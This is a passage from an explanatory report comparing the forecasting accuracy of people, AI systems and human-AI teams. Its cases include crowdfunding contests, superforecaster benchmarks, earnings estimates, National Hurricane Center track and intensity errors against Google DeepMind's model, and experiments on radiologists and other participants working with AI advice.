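Better weights would therefore have avoided the loss, but only by almost ignoring the investor. They would not have produced a noticeable gain, and nobody could have estimated a 4% weight from 30 projects. But an investor only as accurate as this one, whose ranking had just a 0.2 correlation with Gemini's, would have improved the forecast even with equal weights. The loss occurred because the investor was less accurate than Gemini and also mostly agreed with it.

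The contest's design made such agreement more likely. The researchers gave both sides identical summaries to make the comparison fair, so the investors were unlikely to have information that the AI lacked. Amin and colleagues' model of information overlap would predict little benefit from combining their forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold where people have richer information.

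The investors in the tournament also never saw Gemini's ranking, so nobody could move one project whose weakness they recognised and leave most of the ranking alone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well people override an AI's forecasts. It does show that a crude average can do harm, which is useful to know because companies do average forecasts.

Combining AI models with each other can also make forecasts worse. The three best models combined scored about 0.69, lower than any of the three alone. The only pairing that beat Gemini was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be due to chance.

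### Stronger human opponents

Unlike the investors and managers, superforecasters have a proven record as forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave this name to a small group of people who predicted political and economic events unusually well. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

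In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The most accurate of these systems, made by Cassi AI, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, superforecasters 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8.

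However, the two sides did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering new questions since then. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in practice they discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because the contest tested a weaker version of the human method.

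On the market questions, both sides also saw the market's probability from ten days before forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous author, compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI, with that probability. It found that 442 did significantly worse and that none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

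The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. This is augmentation without synergy, with language models in the position of Meehl's counsellors.

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. In the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. It was the first time an AI had won. Entrants predicted, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states would restrict data centres. They earned more points the more accurate their forecasts were and the longer they stayed accurate. One person in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

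A cup like this shows that AI can compete with keen human forecasters over four months, but the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. While the competition was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) described AI's recent placings as closer to exhibition results than to a strict head-to-head test. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters its own AI, so this caution does not reflect a bias against AI.

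Metaculus has a stricter test, FutureEval, which compares a team of ten AI systems with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their record on the site. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions and the AI systems could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the AI team by its results on other questions, which avoids the hindsight problem in the Kickstarter contest. Each team's forecast was a median or average of its members' forecasts.

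The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the real outcome to the Pros' probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20, meaning it gave the real outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In summer 2026 it scored −0.26, a gap in probability of about a quarter of one per cent (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Pros were still ahead, but chance could easily explain a lead that small. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system that summer.

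Professional forecasters also use language models, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, though nobody has reported how much these helped the Pros in these rounds. If they helped substantially, the near-tie is between AI and people who already use AI, and what the people added has not put them clearly ahead.

At that point, price and speed start to matter more than small gains in accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and can take up to a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But Harford argues that people who buy the cheaper forecast miss what they would have learned about the problem by working through it together.

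### Forty out of fifty earnings reports

Predicting company earnings is closer to operational forecasting, because specialists predict the same quantities every quarter for a living. In October 2026 Samaya, a start-up that sells AI to banks and hedge funds, told *Fortune* that it could beat Wall Street analysts, and the magazine's finance editor asked for proof. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes the test that followed.

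*Fortune* and Samaya together chose 50 large companies due to report results between October 26 and November 5. For each one, Samaya supplied an estimate of revenue or earnings per share at least a day before the announcement. *Fortune* compared it with the average of analysts' estimates published by Bloomberg. Samaya's estimate was closer for 40 of the 50 companies. For Verizon, Samaya predicted revenue of $34.52 billion, and the analysts predicted $34.77 billion. The actual figure was $34.31 billion.

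A fair coin would land heads at least 40 times in 50 flips less than once in 80,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation, even allowing for companies that had good or bad quarters for the same reasons. The test's design is a bigger worry. Samaya helped to choose the companies and ran its own system, so readers have to trust that no employee adjusted the numbers. The test also covered only one quarter, and counting wins treats narrow and large ones alike, although Roberts reports that most of Samaya's wins were by a considerable margin.

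Samaya's ten losses may be more informative for a company with its own experts. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, said that the analysts tended to win on very big companies, where banks produce a lot of private research. Samaya had trained mostly on public filings, news and interviews. Raghu has an interest in blaming missing data rather than the system, and ten cases are too few to settle whether that explanation is right. If it is, the analysts' advantage came from access to private research, and they could lose that advantage as soon as Samaya obtains the same research.

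### How close these tasks come to a planner's

The chilled-meals manager has local knowledge that most of these contestants lacked. The Kickstarter managers read about six unfamiliar projects each and had no connection with any of them. A store manager may know that a competitor across the road has closed, or that last week's sales were low because the fridge broke. A contest that gives both sides the same summary excludes such knowledge by design. It can show who uses shared facts better, but a planner's case for overriding the system rests mainly on facts the system lacks.

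Repetition is the other large difference, and it could help either side. A Kickstarter campaign closes only once, whereas a store sells chilled meals every day, so the manager gets regular feedback and the software gets a long record of the same product in the same shop. That record is far better training material than a summary of a new invention. The company can also keep both forecasts and learn how much weight to give each. A one-off contest can't measure who would gain most from this repetition.

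Operational outcomes also depend partly on what the company does. Csaszar and colleagues chose a task in which the public decides the result. They caution that the augmentation trap may not appear where the outcome depends substantially on the forecaster's own actions. In a company, a planner's colleagues set the price and schedule the promotion, sometimes after the software has made its forecast. When a shop sells out, its full demand goes unrecorded, whereas a Kickstarter total is public regardless of the forecast.

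Metaculus comes closest to this kind of work with its numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or what petrol would cost in April. In spring 2026, the AI team beat the Pros on these by an average of 3.47 points but lost on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 27 numerical questions, too few to be confident of the pattern. They also concern national or company-wide totals for which good public data exist, rather than one product in one store.

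None of these contests compared an AI with demand planners forecasting their own products. Hurricane forecasting comes closer to such a test, because specialists and AI models predict the same storms and update their forecasts several times a day, and it is soon clear which forecasts were right.

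## Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts every tropical storm and hurricane in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Since 2025, its forecasters have been able to consult a Google DeepMind AI model that often predicts a storm's path better than they do. They still issue their own forecasts, and after the season the Center publishes how accurate both were. These results show how well experts forecast when they can see a strong AI forecast and are free to depart from it.

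### From model guidance to an official forecast

Every six hours, a forecaster predicts the position of a storm's centre (its track) and its highest sustained wind (its intensity) at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's review of the 2025 season. A forecast based on conditions at noon goes out at 3 p.m. In those three hours, the forecaster compares the output of a dozen or so models, which meteorologists call guidance. Some models solve the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers, and others rely on statistics from past storms. Consensus models combine several others. One of the best, HCCA, weights its component models by past performance and corrects for their usual biases.

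The forecaster then chooses a track and wind speeds and explains the choice in a written discussion. In a 2026 discussion of the weakening storm Iselle, the National Hurricane Center wrote that its new track was "closest to the Google DeepMind ensemble mean".

Many models finish too late for the official forecast. The noon run of the main American physics model, for example, arrives at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast. The Center therefore takes the model's previous run and shifts it to match the storm's actual position and strength at noon. Cangialosi and colleagues score only versions that are ready in time, so forecasters could in principle have seen all of them. They acknowledge that some AI models did not always arrive promptly in 2025. DeepMind's model was also missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, so the comparison excludes those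 storms for every forecast.

After the season, analysts at the Center reconstruct what each storm did. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The intensity error is the gap between the predicted and actual wind speeds, in knots (1.15 mph each), whether the forecast was too high or too low.

### How DeepMind's model works

DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, starts from an estimate of the current state of the global atmosphere and repeatedly predicts the next state, along with the storm's position, winds and size. It uses patterns learned from decades of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), and doesn't solve the equations of physics. The storm records matter because global weather data are too coarse to show how strong a hurricane's winds are.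 An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts relied on such data. In 2025 it predicted tracks very well but had practically no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, so DeepMind can run many with slight variations. It ran 50 at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. The Center scores the average of these forecasts.

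In a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, published in *Nature*, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the verification report, are also among the paper's co-authors, so they have a connection to the model. But measuring the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions leaves little room for favouritism.

### Track and intensity errors in 2025

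The first table gives average track errors in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Pacific: official | Pacific: DeepMind | Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
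| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official ones between 24 and 72 hours ahead, and about the same at four and five days. In the Pacific, its advantage appeared in longer-range forecasts, growing from 6% at 48 hours to 27% at 96. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the Center in the Atlantic. They compare skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a crude baseline. The gap looks smaller on that scale, with DeepMind at 77% and the Center at 72% for 72-hour forecasts.

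The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, but the National Hurricane Center's own figures for 2025 track forecasts contradict this.

The forecasters beat HCCA in 12 of the 16 track comparisons. HCCA was the best consensus model in the Atlantic at every lead time. At 72 hours, the other two, FSSE and TVCA, had track errors of 95.7 and 98.8 nautical miles. In the Pacific, FSSE was slightly more accurate than HCCA between 36 and 72 hours.

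On intensity the forecasters did much better against the AI. These are the average errors in knots.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Pacific: official | Pacific: DeepMind | Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
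| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

In the Pacific, the official forecast beat DeepMind's at every lead time, by 7 to 21%. In the Atlantic, the two were close except at the shortest and longest lead times, where the forecasters did better. Another consensus model, NNIC, beat the official Pacific forecast at 48 and 96 hours.

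The official 12-hour intensity forecasts had 14% smaller errors than DeepMind's in both oceans. This may be because forecasters had information the model lacked. Dan Brown, who runs the Center's forecasting operations, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. But if the Center had to use a shifted earlier run of DeepMind's model, as it does for the big physics models, part of the forecasters' advantage came from having newer data.

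The smaller differences in both tables mean little. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to have similar errors.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with winds of 160 knots, well into Category 5, the highest hurricane category. A week earlier, some models predicted it would reach Haiti as a weak storm, while others predicted it would strengthen and head for Jamaica. DeepMind's model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead, according to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026).

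The forecasters changed their predictions in the same direction, but a little more cautiously. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a slide presentation by Reinhart, one of the Center's senior specialists, gives the sequence. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the forecasters predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. Four days ahead, their predicted track was off by only 11 nautical miles. Nearly three days ahead, when Melissa was a Category 1 hurricane, they predicted Category 5. The Center had never before explicitly forecast such a large increase. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes the decision largely to DeepMind's model.

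In Reinhart's scores for Melissa, the official intensity forecast beat every model, including DeepMind's, up to 96 hours ahead. DeepMind's track forecast was as good as the official one or slightly better. So forecasters with the AI predicted this storm's intensity better than the AI alone did. They also had high-resolution physics models and measurements from aircraft, so we can't tell how much the AI helped. Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science and operations officer, warned against judging a new tool by one storm and noted that traditional models had done better on others.

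The forecasters knew the model fairly well by then. They had tested it for months, and the Center had helped Google train it on the Center's records of past storms. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that these records were one reason the model predicted intensity better than earlier AI models.

### A wider gap in 2026

By September 6, 2026, DeepMind's five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) takes the figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and another co-author of the *Nature* paper. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind's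 track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans in mid-October. Final figures will probably come in the Center's next verification report, since the last one appeared in March.

The 30% depends partly on where the storms were. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms in 2026, while the eastern Pacific had 20, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). In 2025, DeepMind's lead in four- and five-day forecasts was 22 to 27% in the Pacific and close to zero in the Atlantic. An average over mostly Pacific storms would therefore show a large gap even if neither the AI nor the forecasters had changed since 2025.

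The Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, came ashore in the Florida Panhandle on October 9. Physics models had pointed towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model pointed to Florida. KSL describes the official forecasts as following DeepMind's model closely from the start, but two days before landfall the official track still lay west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

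Brennan says in Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) that the official forecast of Isaias's strength was 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's. Brennan adds that the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. Some of the Center's forecasts would therefore have been worse if it had copied the model every time.

### Why the official track is still less accurate

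The forecasters had good reason to be cautious in 2025. Nobody knew in June which of the new AI models would turn out best, and the European one would have misled anyone who trusted its intensity forecasts. In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), Franklin calls DeepMind's model "kind of a black box" that can produce any answer it finds in past data, with no physics to constrain it. Forecasters used to tracing a prediction back to winds and pressures can't easily tell when to doubt such a model.

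That explanation is weaker for 2026, when DeepMind's model was already the favourite before the season began. If inexperience were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed. Instead, the five-day gap rose from about 6% in 2025, weighting the two oceans by their number of forecasts, to 30% in 2026. A different mix of storms and an improved AI could account for much of the rise, but the forecasters show no sign yet of catching up.

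Forecasters also prefer to move the track gradually, because a mayor who has begun an evacuation needs a forecast that won't reverse six hours later. Average error doesn't measure this steadiness. Suppose a new model run shifts the predicted landfall 60 miles east. A forecaster who moves the track 30 miles will be 30 miles off whichever run proves right, while one who moves it the full 60 will be either exactly right or 60 miles off. If the old and new runs are equally likely to be right, both approaches have the same average error. The gradual approach is less accurate on average only if the shifts prove right more often than not, as they should with a good model.

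For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were substantially lower overall than those of the official forecast. But DeepMind's forecasts jumped about, while the official track moved steadily east, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Forecasts can be consistent without being much less accurate. At four and five days ahead in the Atlantic, the official forecasts of 2023 to 2025 were about as accurate as the consensus model TVCA and changed less from one forecast to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues don't make the same comparison with DeepMind's model, which may not always be less consistent than the official forecasts. Brennan told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent than the physics models on Isaias, and gave this as a reason for relying on them.

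Blending with weaker models explains more of the pattern. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brennan describes the official forecast as a blend of the best models. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, DeepMind's track forecasts missed by 66.5 nautical miles, the European physics model's by 102.7 and the American one's by 128.6. That lead was probably too large for an ordinary blend to improve on DeepMind's track forecasts. Several models predicted intensity nearly as well as DeepMind's or better, so a blend had more to gain, and the official intensity forecast matched or beat the AI's.

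Hogsett is right that AI and physics models make different kinds of errors, but that alone doesn't justify giving them similar weights. The Center began to adjust in 2026 by adding DeepMind's model to some of its consensus models. Forecasters who start from those consensus models should now make forecasts closer to the AI's.

The scores can't separate the effects of blending and the preference for consistency, because both keep the official track away from the AI's latest run. Researchers could estimate how much consistency reduces accuracy by smoothing DeepMind's past forecasts until they changed as little from one to the next as the official ones, then scoring them again.

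### Missing baselines and unscored work

Forecasters see the AI's forecast before they issue the official one, so the Center has measured the AI alone and people with AI, but not people alone. The 2025 figures therefore can't show how much the AI helped. For track, they mostly show no synergy.

Comparing 2025 with earlier seasons is a poor way to tell whether the AI improved official forecasts. Official track errors in 2025 were 5 to 14% below the 2020–2024 average in the Atlantic and 17 to 32% below it in the Pacific. But the Pacific storms were easier to predict. A crude baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion also did 5 to 15% better there than usual at most lead times. In the Atlantic, the official forecast's skill rose most at four and five days, where it was about as accurate as DeepMind's. Forecasters may have followed the AI more closely at that range, or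 the improvement may have had nothing to do with the AI.

A 50-mile miss also counts the same in the average error whether it happens over open water or near a city. Forecasters have to decide which coasts need a hurricane watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive, and which need a warning about 36 hours before. They also have to turn a track and a wind speed into advice about flooding and storm surge. For this work, the range of plausible outcomes can matter more than the central forecast.

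*AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes a University at Albany study that tested an earlier version of DeepMind's model on storms around the world from June 2022 to May 2026. The model predicted intensity better on average than the US government's hurricane model, but it tended to forecast winds that were too weak, especially further ahead and when storms strengthened rapidly. Actual winds also fell outside its predicted range more often than they should have. Brian Tang, who led the study, argues that forecasters who know about the bias can allow for it. Forecasters have a similar bias themselves, and official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were too low by an average of 5 knots at four days and 9 knots at five.

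Hogsett says "a resounding 'no'" to whether AI will replace the forecasters. There is a good case for keeping them on intensity and warnings, but a weaker one for having them draw the track by hand. The Center could start from DeepMind's track and require forecasters to give a reason for changing it, such as fresh aircraft data or the need to avoid a sudden reversal. It could then score those changes separately.

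## Experiments on the accuracy of people working with AI

In an experiment, researchers can withhold the AI from some people or on some cases, which provides the baseline missing from the hurricane records. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

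### How the 2024 meta-analysis worked

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their conditions. To be included, a paper had to describe an original experiment and give numerical scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much participants' scores varied. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 comparisons because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways.

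Some experiments measured the percentage of correct answers and others measured speed or quality. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores among participants (the standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. On average, people with AI scored lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a difference of 2.3 points.

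People working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 6.4 points in the same example. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often means that disappointing results went unpublished. The comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI, showed no such sign.

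Despite the average loss, the combination of people and AI beat both people alone and AI alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons in which people made decisions and the researchers scored accuracy.

### Who was better alone

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The table gives average values of g.

| Comparisons | Number | Against the better of the two | Against people alone |
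|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Decisions with a numerical answer | 24 | −0.81 | 0.91 |

(When people were better alone, the last two columns describe the same comparison. They differ slightly because the researchers estimated them in separate models.)

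In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified photographs of birds, with and without help from an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

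Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it, and the two results are consistent with this. On the reviews, people could have reached 69% without being able to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they could have done so by following it in a random 78% of their disagreements. On the birds, choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's would have given a score between 73% and 81%, so to reach 90% people must have had some idea of which answers to trust.

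Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that combining people and AI has an apparent advantage in creative tasks, such as writing or making images, because people can supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine material. This advantage is harder to interpret because the AIs in these experiments were also weaker than the people. In creative tasks the combination beat people alone by 0.52 and AI alone by 1.07, while in decisions it beat people by 0.65 and AI by only 0.22. The researchers analysed one feature at a time, so creative tasks may have looked better only because they involved weaker AIs. The average gain of 0.19 in creative tasks could also be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably wasn't.

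The row for numerical answers is the closest to an operational forecast. It has the largest gain over people alone and the largest loss against the better of people alone and AI alone, though it rests on only 24 comparisons. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the meta-analysis, lists demand forecasting among the tasks in which AI alone did better than people with AI.

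### Whether the human's final say explains the losses

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the meta-analysis is mostly about people as final reviewers. If reviewers start from their own judgment and move only part of the way towards a better AI's answer, they will do better than people alone but worse than the AI. The averages roughly fit this pattern. When the AI was better alone, people with AI scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, closing a little more than half of the gap between people and the AI.

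Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and all three contradict the main pattern.

- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built an AI that estimated, for each image, whether it or a person was more likely to classify it correctly, and assigned the image accordingly. The AI scored 75% alone and people scored 67%, but together they reached 84%.
- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give an AI feedback about each patient, after which the AI made the assessment. The therapists scored 75% alone, the AI 87% and the two together 93%.
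- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. People writing alone earned 5.8 out of 7 for quality, but only 5.5 when editing the AI's drafts, which earned 4.7 unedited.

Synergy occurred in the two experiments where the AI was stronger than the people, but not in the one where the people were stronger. The average gain across these experiments was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is far too wide to show that dividing the work is generally better. Still, the first two experiments show that people can improve on a stronger AI's performance when they aren't reviewing its answers.

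### Newer systems

All of these experiments predate July 2023, and most used AI that could do only one task. The average loss came mostly from 2020 (−0.56) and 2021 (−0.47), and there was none in 2022 (0.01) or 2023 (0.11). People may have become better at working with AI, or researchers better at designing the systems. But the AIs had also lost much of their lead over the participants. The combination went from scoring 0.21 below AI alone in 2020 to 0.82 above it in 2022, although its gain over people alone hardly changed.

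More recent evidence doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. The later *AutoAnalysis* by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI, and its experiments hardly overlap with the earlier set. It puts the average gain from working with AI at 0.53 compared with people alone, and the average loss at 0.35 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. The loss is averaged over 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the eight most unusual. Because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably well behind the best now available.

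*AutoAnalysis* also finds more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work, but the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

### Radiologists with an AI that beat most of them

Averages across experiments can't explain why people gain so little from a good AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists hired through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions.

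The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked. Some radiologists judged different patients in each condition, while others judged the same patients repeatedly, with at least two weeks in between so that they would forget their earlier answers.

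Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history did. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) converted the same radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no answers, which were right 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it.

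The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident but fell when it was uncertain. It also improved when the radiologists were unsure and fell when they were confident. The small average effect therefore combines gains in some cases with losses in others.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. Correlation neglect can make diagnoses worse on average than having no AI, while giving the prediction too little weight can only waste some of its value.

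Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist and an AI both put one patient's chance at 35% because of the same shadow. The radiologist's estimate should stay at 35%, but a radiologist who gives the AI's prediction even half the weight of independent evidence will raise it to 54% and conclude that the patient probably has the condition. When the AI is nearly certain, moving towards its prediction usually helps, even if the radiologist moves too far or not far enough.

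*AutoAnalysis* can't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also finds that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how a hospital should assign cases, given both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist without the AI, depending on what the AI predicted. Showing the prediction to a radiologist was rarely best, though it would be best for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. These are calculations from the experiment's results, and nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would perform equally well if they received only the cases the AI passed on.

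### People who know how good they are

People also differ in how much they gain from the same AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues studied this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026), using a task that needs no training. They showed 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, to 732 Americans recruited through Prolific, and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21.

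The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI's estimate for half of the photographs and told them it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Everyone who finished earned $5, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $5.

Participants' answers without the AI provided measures of their ability and calibration. Ability is the share of photographs they classified correctly, counting any probability above 50% as "over 21". Calibration is how closely their average confidence matched that share. Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 65% of the time is overconfident by 25 points.

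Participants who were bad at the task and knew they were gained the most from the AI. Those with less ability gained more because they had more room to improve. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more, and an improvement of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with a 20% larger benefit.

Two participants might each be right 65% of the time, but one is 65% sure that a face is over 21 and the other is 85% sure. If the AI is 75% sure that the person is younger, the first has good reason to switch to the AI's answer, but the second sees no need to, despite being no more accurate. Participants with low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain missed part of the benefit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were well calibrated, the AI would reduce the gap between strong and weak performers by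 nearly twice as much.

However, this is a weak form of calibration because it compares only averages. A participant who is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time gets a perfect score, even with no idea which answers are wrong. Peng and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that even full calibration doesn't guarantee a good way of settling disagreements. So the advantage that Caplin and colleagues found may not extend to every task or every AI.

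Martin, who also co-wrote the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI, which is almost as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. But when Martin used a stricter measure, which compares confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands, the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

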